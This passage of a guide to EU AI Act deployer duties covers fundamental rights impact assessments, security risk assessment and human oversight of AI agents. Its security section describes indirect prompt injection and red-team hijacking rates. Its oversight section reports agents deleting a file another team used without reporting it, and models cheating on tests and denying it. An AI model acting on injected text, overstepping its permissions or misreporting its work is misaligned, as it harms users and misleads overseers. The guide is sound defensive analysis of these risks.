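Elements (b) and (f) deserve more attention for an agent than for a scoring tool. Caseworkers consult a scoring tool once per case, whereas an agent may query registers and write to applicants several times before anyone looks at the file. "Frequency" should therefore include the agent's individual actions. A complaints procedure limited to final decisions would not help an applicant who gives up after the agent's third request for documents.

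The Commission has drafted the form in which deployers will have to provide these answers. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the template follows the structure of Article 27(1) and guides deployers through it with questions. The AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. A draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The electricity supplier should consult this notice before it settles its position on public services.

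The Commission is accepting comments on the draft template until 15 January 2027. It invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems, but the deadline for volunteering passed on 4 December. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission will offer it as an online tool. The wording may change before then, but the six elements are set by Article 27 and will stay the same unless the legislature amends it, so deployers can start collecting the facts now.

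### Notifying the authority and keeping the assessment current

After completing the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the filled-out template. Article 27 sets no waiting period and does not require the authority to approve the assessment or to reply. The deployer may be exempt from notifying only if an authority has exceptionally allowed the system onto the market before its conformity assessment, for example for public security.

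National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, may also read the assessment. Under Article 77, as amended in July, they can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work, and that authority can request it from the deployer. The benefits office should therefore write its FRIA for readers who know discrimination law but have never seen the agent.

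The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment the provider has already carried out. A second benefits office in the same city could probably do this if its agent has the same registers and permissions, but it should not if the agent can also read bank statements, because that access creates different risks.

If the deployer considers during use that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date, it must update the information. For an agent, a new register or a new kind of message changes element (a), and a new model may change the risks in element (d). Article 27 does not specify whether the deployer must notify the authority again, but sending the updated template is safer and takes little effort.

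Timing is less clear for agents already in use. If the vendor had put the benefits agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the city could have relied on the transitional rule until the agent's design changed significantly, or until 2 August 2030 at the latest. By then, the "first use" might be years in the past. An office in that position should still do the assessment by the deadline. One could argue that it is too late for a FRIA, but this would exempt the longest-running systems and is hard to reconcile with the duty to comply by 2030.

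### Reusing the DPIA in the FRIA

The benefits office also needs a DPIA, because it systematically evaluates people and uses the evaluation to decide whether they receive money. Much of the factual work is the same for both assessments. Before July 2026, Article 27(4) required only that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA, which left open how much the deployer could reuse. It now allows the deployer to cross-refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy relevant parts into the FRIA. The template must allow for this where relevant. The article's page on artificialintelligenceact.eu prints the old wording of paragraphs 4 and 5 directly after the new, which could confuse deployers who look it up there.

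The permission applies only where the DPIA already meets an obligation under Article 27, so retitling the DPIA is not enough. The office can usually reuse the DPIA's description of the process, the list of people affected, the data-related risks and the safeguards against them. A DPIA is less likely to cover the frequency of use, the oversight arrangements from the provider's instructions or the harm from losing a benefit.

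*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports a more basic objection to relying on the DPIA from Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor who wrote a method for assessing fundamental rights at the request of the Commission's research department. Mantelero finds that DPIAs give little attention to rights other than data protection, though they should consider them. Assessors explain their conclusions in the categories of data protection law, which hides how they weighed the other rights. For instance, an office might show that its agent uses only accurate and necessary income data without ever asking whether the agent's requests for documents discourage disabled applicants.

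The office should therefore reuse the DPIA's facts more freely than its conclusions. It should also cite a dated version of it and attach the cited sections, because the market surveillance authority does not automatically receive the DPIA.

Software could take over some of this work. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) compares the information that goes into the two assessments so that a tool could carry it from one to the other. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, already combines them in one document. The user describes the project once, checks separately whether each assessment is necessary, and then completes both. The DPIA takes up about 40 of the template's 64 pages and the FRIA about five. The FRIA is short partly by design, but a team that works through the template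 in order will reach the other rights last and will probably give them less attention.

### Rating the risks to each right

Article 27 requires deployers to identify specific risks but does not prescribe a scale for them. The most developed method is Mantelero's. Mantelero published an article on the elements of a model template in 2024, and *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the method for researchers who apply for EU funding. The 2026 note is aligned with the AI Act but "does not constitute official EU guidance". It does not take account of the July 2026 amendments, but these do not affect the scoring, so the method remains usable.

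The Catalan Data Protection Authority has turned a closely related model into free software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes the first version, published on 7 October. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives four ratings for each right and enters measures. The program then recalculates the risk and exports the result as a PDF or Word file. It runs on the user's computer without remote connections, so a deployer can enter details of its security arrangements. The authority first presented the underlying model in January 2025, after working groups tried it on four real cases.

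The ratings for the probability of harm and the number of people exposed combine to give the likelihood, and those for the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it combine to give the severity. Likelihood and severity together give the overall risk to that right. Every step uses the same four levels: low, medium, high and very high.

The benefits office might rate its agent by running it on 500 closed cases. Suppose the agent wrongly proposes refusal in 20, nearly all of them from people with irregular incomes. The office rates the probability as medium. It rates exposure as high because a third of its applicants have irregular incomes, so the combined likelihood is high. A wrong refusal can cost a family its home, so the gravity is very high. A back payment will not necessarily get the home back, so the effort needed to reverse the harm is high, and the combined severity is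 very high. The office is being cautious here by always taking the higher of the two ratings it combines.

| Right in the EU Charter | How the agent could harm it | Likelihood | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance (Article 34) | It misreads irregular income and proposes a wrong refusal | High | Very high | Very high |
| Non-discrimination (Article 21) | It asks people with foreign documents for more proof, and more of them give up | Medium | High | High |
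| Protection of personal data (Article 8) | It opens register entries that the case does not require | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Effective remedy (Article 47) | It gives reasons too vague for the applicant to challenge | Low | Medium | Medium |

Averaging the ratings in the last column can hide a serious risk. If low counts as one and very high as four, the average is 2.75, a little below "high". The office could bring it down to about 1.8, below "medium", by adding five rights that the agent barely affects, each rated low, even though somebody would be just as likely to lose their home because of the agent.

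Mantelero's method therefore gives no numerical score and does not average across rights. This fits Article 52(1) of the Charter, which requires any limitation of a right to be necessary and proportionate and to respect the essence of that right. Careful handling of personal data cannot justify a wrongful refusal of benefits, and the people whose data is protected may not be the people refused. Averaging the risk levels would also be mathematically doubtful, because they only rank risks and do not show, for example, that "very high" is twice as bad as "medium".

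Rating each right separately makes it harder to compare systems. A city with thirty agents has to decide which to examine first, and several ratings per agent don't produce a single ranking. It could sort the agents by their worst rating, which keeps serious risks visible. Separate ratings can also miss harms that accumulate for one person, as when an applicant faces extra document requests and is then wrongly refused. The office has to describe such combinations in words.

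### From the ratings to changes in the agent

The ratings are useful only if the office acts on them. It could stop the agent from proposing refusals, so that the agent either proposes approval or passes the case to a caseworker without a recommendation. It could also keep paying current recipients until a caseworker has decided, and offer new applicants an advance. These changes might reduce the likelihood of harm to the right to social assistance to low and its severity to medium. The office could check whether the lower likelihood is justified by running the changed agent on the closed cases again.

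Checking for discrimination is more difficult, because the office may need data that it otherwise should not use. Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or disability, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and no other party may have access to it. This last condition is hard to meet when an agent runs on its vendor's servers, so the office would do better to export the agent's decisions and compare them with the sensitive data on its own systems. Article 4a does not oblige anyone to run such a check.

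If processing people's data still poses a high risk to them after these changes, the office must consult the data protection authority. The FRIA has no equivalent step. An office that rates the remaining risk to social assistance as very high must still notify the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not itself forbid the office from going ahead.

### Do these assessments become form-filling?

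The Spanish consumer organisation CECU thinks the FRIA could easily become a formality. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) describes it as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template. CECU also criticises its limited scope and calls for active participation in the assessments and effective transparency. Article 27 largely supports these criticisms. The organisation that wants to use the agent chooses the ratings, nobody has to approve them, and the article does not require it to consult the people affected. The GDPR does require controllers to seek those people's views, but only "where appropriate", which gives controllers a lot of discretion.

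Defenders of the assessments mostly reply that they are worth doing well. In a press release from FRA (2025), the director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights calls assessing rights risks "good practice and good for business" and argues that it creates legal certainty. But the agency also wants oversight authorities to have enough money, staff and technical support, which concedes part of CECU's point, since sending an authority a completed template doesn't protect anyone if it has no staff to read it. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights and mainly for public authorities, sets out a five-phase process meant to improve the assessments themselves.

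Experience with DPIAs gives the defenders a better argument. Rijo mentions that FC Barcelona was fined under Article 35 even though it had done an assessment, which rated 14 of 17 risks as low. A completed form evidently did not satisfy the regulator. But one case is little evidence of how often authorities look that closely, and the market surveillance authorities that will receive FRIAs have no track record yet. DPIALab, a research group in Brussels, still warned in its comments on the EDPB's template that DPIAs should not become a mere compliance exercise, and asked for better coordination with the assessments under the AI Act.

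Starting an assessment after the organisation has signed the contract and set the launch date is a greater danger than using a standard form, because by then the only convenient answer is that the risks are acceptable. Standard forms let an authority compare many benefits agents and notice when several cities have submitted the same text. Mantelero's university said the Catalan cases showed that assessors could do without long checklists. The Catalan authority warns that its tool's results depend on what the organisation enters.

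A deployer can show that it did more than fill in a form by keeping the evidence behind the final version of its assessment. For the benefits office, this would include the results from the 500 closed cases, the ratings before and after each measure, the data protection officer's advice, and any comments from caseworkers and claimants' groups. The most persuasive document would be the dated record of the change to the agent's settings that removed its ability to propose refusals.

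## Assessing the security risks of the agent

When the benefits office runs its agent on 500 closed cases, it learns how often the agent makes mistakes, but not what happens when somebody sends a document designed to mislead the agent. An agent reads text from strangers and also holds access rights, so whoever writes the text may gain some control over how the agent uses those rights. The deployer has to assess this risk too, mainly under the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA, which all apply now. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement applies only to providers of high-risk systems.

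### How a document can redirect an agent

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that current models do not reliably separate the two. If an email contains an instruction, an ordinary mail program only displays it, but an agent may carry it out. An attacker therefore needs no password, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and the US standards institute NIST also uses the term "agent hijacking".

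The user may not notice an indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which still looks normal.

How much damage an attacker can do depends on the agent's permissions. Joint guidance from ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to this agent gains all of that access, and can change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the logs record these actions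 as a trusted agent using valid permissions.

An agent can cause harm without being attacked. Syed and colleagues give the examples of an agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old" and one that calls an outside service 10,000 times in a loop. Memory adds further risks, because an agent that keeps notes between sessions may repeat one person's health data to someone else, and false information planted in those notes can affect its work long afterwards.

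Errors spread when agents rely on each other. If one agent misreads an account number on an invoice, the next may treat the number as verified and pay the wrong company. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) want organisations to analyse such chain reactions before they approve an agent. They concede that there may be too many interacting agents for a human analyst to work through, so the analysis may need help from AI.

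### How often hidden instructions work

The most extensive measurement comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools in areas such as finance and healthcare, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. Each participant controlled one piece of text, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer.

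About 3% of the attack attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Agents that used tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than those that wrote code (2.5%), which is a concern for offices, where most agents use tools.

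These rates may overstate the chance that a given hostile email will work, because the participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker rarely has this information. The rates may also understate the risk, because they count clumsy attempts along with skilled ones, and good attacks can be reused. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

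Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in another Gray Swan test, a single "very strong" attack got past that model 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would have been about 99%, so some set-ups evidently hold up well under repeated attack while others fail quickly.

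An agent's security risk can depend as much on its setting as on its model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. On Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. They failed in all 129 browser scenarios, whereas VentureBeat had reported a hijacking rate of about 31% for the predecessor's browser agent before safeguards took effect. The browser result is impressive, but it concerns Anthropic's own software.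 Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

Deployers should check which kind of attack a vendor's failure rate covers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, but on an average of 3.77% of attacks that hid instructions in content an agent processes, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The first figure alone is of little use in assessing an email agent, because the emails it reads can contain hidden instructions.

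The deployer should ask for results on the exact model, in the setting closest to its own, with the number of attempts. It should also ask which model answers when a safeguard blocks a request, because in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, some blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8, as they do in Anthropic's products. Better evidence on complete agents may come soon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a Gray Swan bounty programme for attacks on agent software already in use, and mentions new rounds of the original competition, the latest in August.

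### Which laws require the assessment

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them resistant to attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. For Annex III uses, this duty starts on 2 December 2027. The provider must also state in the instructions for use what level of cybersecurity it has tested, and the deployer can use this statement in its own assessment. The vendor of an email agent that is not high-risk doesn't have to supply the statement, so the deployer should ask for it in the contract.

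The table sets out the deployer's own duties.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | What must be in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 32 GDPR | Every controller, and every processor that handles personal data for one | Security appropriate to the risk to people, with regular tests of the measures | No set form, but the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance; its record of processing describes the measures in general terms where possible |
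| Article 21 NIS2 | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors and some smaller ones, under national law | Proportionate measures in at least ten areas, including risk analysis, suppliers, access control and incident handling | Policies on risk analysis and system security, and procedures for checking whether the measures work |
| DORA, mainly Articles 5 to 9 | Banks, insurers, investment firms, payment institutions and most other financial firms | A framework for managing technology risk, and a new assessment at each major change | The framework, with a review at least once a year, and an inventory of systems and the functions they support |

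DORA has lighter rules for the smallest firms. For a bank, its risk-management rules take the place of Article 21 NIS2.

Article 21 of NIS2 covers the systems that an organisation uses for its operations or services, so it applies to the electricity supplier's customer mailbox as well as its control room. Under Article 20, the supplier's management must approve and oversee the security measures. One document can serve both NIS2 and the GDPR if it rates harm to customers, which the GDPR covers, separately from harm to the supplier's services.

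Some of the wording in these security rules does not fit agents well. Article 32(4) GDPR requires controllers to ensure that people working under their authority process personal data only on the controller's instructions. An agent that obeys a stranger's email does what this rule is meant to prevent, but the rule covers only natural persons, so the deployer has to rely on its general duty to provide appropriate security. NIS2 lists multi-factor authentication among its measures, where appropriate, but an agent signs in with a digital key and cannot confirm the login on a phone. A reasonable substitute is to give each agent its own identity and short-lived keys. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share.

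### Why access limits belong outside the model

Least privilege means that every person and program should have only the access its task requires. DORA comes closest to stating this as a rule for deployers, because Article 9 requires financial firms to limit access to what legitimate and approved functions need. Under the GDPR and NIS2, the principle mostly follows from the duty to take appropriate measures, since a deployer would struggle to justify access rights that its agent never uses.

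The limit's reliability also depends on where the deployer enforces it. A vendor can instruct an agent never to send customer data to outside addresses, but the model processes that instruction as text alongside whatever the attacker has written, and a clever message may override it. A mail gateway that delivers replies only to the customer's registered address is much more reliable, because it runs ordinary code that blocks any other recipient, whatever the attacker gets the model to do.

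Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the AI Act. They argue that any standard that implements the cybersecurity requirement for agents with tools, as the draft prEN 18282 is meant to, must deal with privileges in the system's architecture. Dziemian and colleagues base theirs on data showing that one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They therefore doubt that training models to resist will be enough, and call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering its actions.

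The system should check permissions every time the agent acts. If it checks them only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

Tight limits make an agent less useful, so deployers will feel pressure to loosen them. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. EU law contains no such restriction, and the GDPR lets a controller take the cost of security measures into account. Still, a deployer that grants broad access for convenience should be ready to explain why narrower access would not have worked.

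### One assessment, step by step

Suppose the electricity supplier wants a second agent to answer the emails it gets from customers, about 600 a day. The agent would look up the customer's account, write a reply and send it. The IT security officer, the customer service manager and the data protection officer assess it before launch.

The team first lists the assets, meaning whatever an attack could damage. These include customers' addresses, bank details and consumption data, and the notes on households that depend on medical equipment, which are health data. The team adds the mailbox, the agent's keys and the company's ability to answer customers. It also lists the company's email address, because customers would trust a fraudulent message sent from it.

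Next, the team compares the agent's permissions with its task. The vendor's standard set-up lets the agent read and change the whole customer database, open every mailbox in the department, send email to any address and keep notes from one conversation to the next. To answer an email, it only needs to read one account and write to one person.

The team then lists threats and rates them on the four levels that the benefits office used. It considers hidden instructions likely because anyone can email the address. If 200 hostile emails arrive in a year and one in a hundred works, the supplier should expect two successful attacks a year. The number of emails and the success rate are both guesses, but even if the result is four times too high, the supplier should still expect one successful attack every two years.

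| Threat | Likelihood and impact before controls | Control outside the model | Likelihood and impact after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent send customers' data to a stranger | High, very high | The database releases only the account registered to the sender's address, without health notes; the gateway replies only to that address | Low, medium |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent change a customer's bank details | High, high | No write access; customers change their details on the website | Low, low |
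| Planted or leftover notes distort later replies | Medium, high | The system deletes the agent's notes after each conversation | Low, low |
| The agent sends thousands of replies in a loop | Low, high | The gateway allows three replies per conversation and 1,000 a day | Low, low |
| The invoice agent acts on an error by the email agent | Medium, high | The invoice agent accepts no data from the email agent | Low, low |

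The team tests the controls by using an administrator's authority to instruct the agent to write to an outside test address and open a second customer's account. The gateway should block the message, and the database should deny access to the account. This is better evidence than sending the agent fifty emails with hidden instructions, because if the agent ignored them all, that would show only that those fifty had failed. The team repeats the test after each update and keeps the results, since the GDPR calls for regular testing.

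Even with these controls, somebody who has taken over a customer's mailbox can obtain that customer's data, and the agent can still send a wrong or offensive reply. The controls greatly reduce what an attacker gains by misleading the model, but they do not make it harder to mislead. If the remaining risk to customers were high, the supplier would again have to consult the data protection authority.

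The last step is sign-off by a named person with the power to refuse. The Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets detailed NIS2 rules for cloud companies, managed service providers and some other digital businesses. It requires management, or accountable staff who report to management, to accept the remaining risks. The regulation does not bind an electricity supplier, but it is a sensible model. The entry might read: "Approved on 12 January 2027 for customer enquiries, with read access to one account per conversation. Remaining risk accepted: disclosure to a person who controls the customer's mailbox. Reassess after a new tool, a new model, wider access or an incident." The record should also identify who must start the separate breach-reporting procedures if an attack succeeds.

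### What OWASP and ENISA add

OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its list of common web security flaws, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. In its announcement, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review board with representatives from bodies such as NIST and the European Commission. The list begins with attacks that hijack an agent's goals and ends with rogue agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the eight risks in between:

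- misuse of legitimate tools;
- abuse of identities and privileges;
- compromised tools, plug-ins or other components from suppliers;
- unsafe execution of code;
- poisoned memory;
- unprotected messages between agents;
- failures that cascade from one agent to others;
- exploitation of people's excessive trust in agents.

The supplier's team would find gaps if it checked its table against this list. It has not considered a compromised plug-in from the vendor, or a service employee who approves a refund because the agent's note sounded confident. Shah argues in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*, a guide from the security company Aikido, that agents create openings for attack that do not fit neatly into traditional application security. OWASP therefore supplements least privilege with "least agency", the principle that an agent should have no more autonomy than its task requires.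 For instance, the email agent could answer questions about bills by itself but only draft replies to complaints.

In a dispute, an authority may ask why a deployer overlooked a threat described in OWASP's well-known public list, because Article 32 GDPR and Article 21 NIS2 both refer to the state of the art. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend OWASP's work for modelling threats, which would make the omission harder to defend. The list is not law, nor is it an official EU position, although a Commission representative sits on the review board.

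The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has published guidance on the risk-management measures in NIS2. According to ENISA's *Publications* page, this guidance supports several types of entities in digital infrastructure, ICT service management and digital services. It therefore suits the company that hosts the agent better than the electricity supplier, though the supplier can use its methods. Nannini and colleagues also mention an older ENISA publication on autonomous agents, which predates the AI Act's standards and covers false identities, escalating privileges and poisoned memory.

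ENISA's July 2026 publication on cybersecurity and the most advanced AI models (ENISA, 2026) deals mainly with attackers who use AI and, according to its legal notice, is intended for information only. ENISA nevertheless recommends that risk assessments combine logging and monitoring with access controls and safeguards that work while the AI is running. It also cites industry research in which the median time between an attacker's first access and the theft of data had fallen to 72 minutes. If the supplier relies only on reading the email agent's logs each morning, it will probably discover a theft hours after it happens.

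## Human oversight, monitoring and stopping the agent

Reading the logs each morning is too slow, so somebody has to watch the agent while it works and be able to switch it off. Article 26 of the AI Act will require this for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The requirement will cover the city's benefits agent, due to start in March 2028, but not the electricity supplier's email agent.

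Two other rules already apply. Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, covers every deployer. Article 22 GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 would still apply to the benefits agent if a caseworker approved every proposal without reading it, because data protection regulators expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

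### The operating duties in Article 26

The table applies the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page to the benefits office.

| Duty | What the office could do | What would show that it did so |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system according to the instructions for use (paragraph 1) | Block every register and message type that the instructions exclude | The agent's settings, checked line by line against the instructions |
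| Assign competent people to oversee it (paragraph 2) | Name two caseworkers and a deputy, who may stop the agent without asking a manager | Written appointments, training records, time set aside in the rota |
| Check the input data it controls (paragraph 4) | Test whether the application form and scans work for irregular incomes and foreign documents | Dated test results and corrections to the form |
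| Monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant (paragraph 5) | Review a random sample of cases each month and track complaints | Review results and messages to the provider |
| Warn of a risk and suspend use (paragraph 5) | Notify the provider and the market surveillance authority, and switch the agent off | The notices, and a record of when the agent stopped |

The provider decides which oversight measures the system needs, and Article 26(3) lets the deployer decide how to organise its staff to carry them out. Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it.

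Overseers need "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Even with formal authority, a caseworker whose manager counts closed cases will hesitate to stop an agent that closes forty a day. The office should therefore state in writing that nobody will hold a mistaken stop against the person who ordered it.

The deployer must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only as far as it controls the data. The office controls its application form but not the tax register. An agent also fetches data for itself, which Article 26 does not address directly. The office decides which sources the agent may search, so it should assume that the requirement covers this choice and check whether each source is suitable.

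For banks and other financial institutions, complying with the internal governance rules of financial law counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty. They still have to assign people to oversee the system.

### When to suspend the agent, and how

If the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1), it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. Article 79(1) covers risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for such a system. The deployer does not need proof or the provider's agreement before acting. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules.

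The office would have to suspend the benefits agent if it misread the payslips of everyone paid by the hour, but normally not for a single misread payslip. If the office had caused the problem by ignoring the instructions, the duty to suspend would not strictly apply as worded, but the office would already be in breach of paragraph 1 and should stop the agent anyway.

Suspending an agent can take time and leave work unfinished. Suppose the benefits agent takes 60 steps per application, counting every register query, document and message. With 900 applications a month, that makes 54,000 steps, or more than five a minute during office hours. If it takes ten minutes to find the person with the right password, the agent takes over fifty more steps. Stopping it may also leave letters unsent and applicants' cases half-finished.

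The stop procedure should work without relying on the agent. The office withdraws the agent's access keys, holds its outgoing messages, lists the unfinished cases and passes them to caseworkers. It should rehearse the procedure before launch and record how long it took. Article 26 does not specify when use may resume, so the office should require a named person to approve the restart after testing the correction.

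### Training staff under Article 4 and Article 26

According to the recitals of the AI Omnibus, the EU softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4 because strict obligations did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The duty still covers contractors who operate the agent on the deployer's behalf. The deployer must take account of the knowledge and experience of the people using the system, the setting in which they use it, and the people it affects.

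It would be sensible for the electricity supplier to give everyone who works with the email agent an hour's training on hidden instructions, and to record who attended and what the session covered. The Commission must publish practical examples on its information platform for the Act, and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

Article 26(2) requires the overseers of a high-risk agent to have the necessary competence, so the deployer cannot rely on the softer wording for them. An attendance list would be weak evidence of competence. The benefits office could test its overseers on ten old cases with known errors and keep their answers as evidence.

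### The missing guidelines on Article 26

The amended Article 96 sets no deadline for the Commission's guidelines on Article 26, although the same amendment gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 for guidelines on AI in regulated products. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported in January that the Commission would develop its guidance on high-risk systems that year. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, published by a Cypriot organisation, lists the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems among the topics of the planned guidelines.

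By early December 2026, the European Commission did not appear to have published even draft guidance on Article 26. Its drafts on classification and the fundamental rights assessment concern other articles, and its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted in July, cover Article 50. The Commission must issue guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers monitor systems already on the market. That guidance will be relevant to deployers because providers will probably ask them for some of the data.

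### Which steps a person should approve

Article 26 does not require a person to approve every step, and this would be impractical for most agents. The office has three basic options, which it can combine. The times in the table are assumptions.

| Option | Work for 900 applications a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 54,000 approvals at 20 seconds each, or 300 hours | Two full-time caseworkers would mostly approve harmless register queries |
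| Approve risky actions only | 2,700 approvals at three minutes each, or 135 hours | Somebody has to define "risky" in advance |
| Review finished cases | 150 cases at 20 minutes each, or 50 hours | The letters have gone out and the harm may be done |

A caseworker who must approve every step is unlikely to keep reading closely after the first thousand harmless queries. The office can review easily reversible actions once a case is finished. For other actions, it should require approval if the action is hard to undo, affects somebody's rights or falls outside the agent's normal pattern. Ordinary software, not the agent, should enforce this rule, as with access limits.

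Steps that look routine can cause harm. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. A person asked to approve the deletion would have caught the mistake only if the screen showed who else was using the file. The benefits office has a similar problem with repeated document requests, so its approval screen should show how many the agent has already sent.

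### How well people catch an automated system's mistakes

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which people performed a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to point out an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than those working without it. Some also followed its wrong recommendations even though other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

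When an agent is nearly always right, caseworkers in a benefits office face the same temptation as people using a flight simulator. Reviewing an agent's records is also difficult. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting agents that pass a task's checks while violating its intent. Its tasks therefore include detectable shortcuts, so that software can register when an agent takes one.

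A reviewer should compare the agent's summary with independent records, such as the mail gateway's list of letters sent, because asking the agent what it did is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

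The office can also test how well its reviewers catch errors. It could add 40 proposals with known errors to the approval queue over a month, making sure that none reaches an applicant. If the caseworkers catch 28, their detection rate is about 70%. The office should tell staff that it runs such tests and consult their representatives first, since it would be monitoring employees.

### How many cases to review

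Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of applications, independently each time. The chance that any one application is free of such a mistake is 0.995, and the chance that *n* applications all are is 0.995 to the power of *n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, the office needs this figure to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 597.6

The office must therefore review 598 applications. A sample of 100 would give it only a 39% chance of seeing a mistake. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. If they catch 70%, the rate they can observe falls to 0.35%, and they must review 855 applications.

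At 150 reviews a month, 598 reviews take four months. If the vendor replaces the model in the third month, the earlier reviews provide little evidence about the new version. Even if the reviews find no mistakes, the agent could still have an error rate just below 0.5% and get about four of the office's 900 monthly applications wrong.

In practice, mistakes also tend to cluster in particular kinds of cases. If they all involve foreign documents, which appear in 5% of applications, a random sample of 598 would contain only about 30 such cases. The office should draw an additional sample from the groups that its fundamental rights assessment identified as most at risk.

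### What published cheating rates can tell a deployer

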